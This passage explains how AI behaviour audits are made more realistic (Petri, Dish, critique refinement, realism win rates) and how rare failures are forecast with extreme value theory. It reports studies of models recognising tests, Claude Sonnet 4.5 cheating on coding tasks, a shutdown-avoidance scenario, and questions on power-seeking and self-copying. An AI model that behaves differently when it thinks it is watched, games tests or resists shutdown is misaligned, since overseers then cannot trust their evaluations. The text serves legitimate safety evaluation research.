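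An unrealistic prompt can also create a failure. For example, a model might treat an obviously staged scene as fiction and play the villain. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* cites evidence that Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested, but that some other models misbehave less.

The simplest measure of recognition is how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many of the instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible turns. On Claude models, the two changes together cut such statements by a median of 47.3%. The rewriting alone cut them by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. Misbehaviour stayed broadly the same for most models. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities were now less obvious and the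 models sometimes missed them.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore used a *realism win rate*. A judge sees a test conversation beside a real one and has to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it picks the test conversation instead, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. In 50 audits of programming tasks with a test that no honest solution could pass, the win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real background instructions, tool descriptions and code. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the tasks did not change significantly. However, with only 50 audits per version, a cheating rate near 50% would have had to change by about 20 percentage points for the change to be significant.

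Real materials help less when the situation is suspicious. In a scenario where the model learns it will be shut down and could prevent it, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3%.

The realism judge sometimes rejects real conversations, just as a density model rejects rare but real pictures. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classed real conversations as tests, and that it was most suspicious of those with harmful requests. A tester who keeps only the conversations such a judge accepts will tend to discard strange and distressing ones that do take place.

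The newest measurements come from critique refinement, a method tested in *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*. The auditor drafts its next message, the target comments on how realistic it is, and the auditor revises it. The target then picks the most realistic version. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and halved stated recognition of the test. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that subtler, more gradual pressure works better on the Claude models, while the scenarios for GPT-5.5 became less harmful.

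For programming tasks, the team also used Dish, an add-on to Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it audits the model inside the software that would surround it in real use, including the actual background instructions and tools. Dish raised the win rate for all five models tested, and combining it with critique refinement raised it further. Dish left concerning behaviour roughly unchanged.

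Critique refinement uses a lot of extra compute. When the team used a similar amount on longer audits with about eight or nine branches each, the most concerning branch scored higher than the refined audits but was less realistic. Part of that higher score may be due to selection bias. Even with both methods, the win rate stayed below 50%. So the modest changes in behaviour so far come from tests that a model can still often distinguish from real use, and a test it can't recognise might give a different result.

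### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size, using the test prompts most likely to cause them. Even if all 1,000 test prompts get good answers, some are more likely than others to elicit a bad one. The researchers use the highest of these elicitation probabilities to estimate how high the probabilities might go in a larger set of prompts.

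They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for large ψ the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b. At the score that one prompt in n exceeds, that share is 1/n, so

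−ln n = aψ + b

Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = A n^(−c)

where c = −1/a and A = e^(b/a). Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose that in 1,000 test prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. The values of −ln Q are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. At 10,000 prompts, −ln Q is 3.1, a probability of 4.6%. At 100,000, it is 2.0, or 13%. The tester would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to cause the behaviour about one time in eight, compared with about one time in 100 for the worst prompt in the test.

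A dangerous behaviour can be likely to appear across many prompts even if each prompt is very unlikely to elicit it. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one answer shows it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy oneself elsewhere. The second test is closer to ordinary use, because only the assistant's role and personality varied, for example from sales to medicine. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked most forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, but used up to 500,000 to check forecasts of the chance of at least one occurrence. The table compares their method with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors are in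 powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Tail method | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of prompts above a threshold (from 1,000 prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one occurrence (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
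| Multiple choice: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. For that same quantity, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit, so it errs on the safe side more often.

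Most of these tests used the probability of one specific output, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt and looked for a key word in each. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Sampling answers measures something closer to what a tester wants to know, but it takes far more computing.

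The forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the trend in the highest test scores continues smoothly beyond the test. A local vulnerability can break the second assumption. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 falls in a narrow category where the model always fails, and scores on other prompts don't indicate this. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none from the category, and the line through the ten highest scores will then be the same whether or not the category exists.
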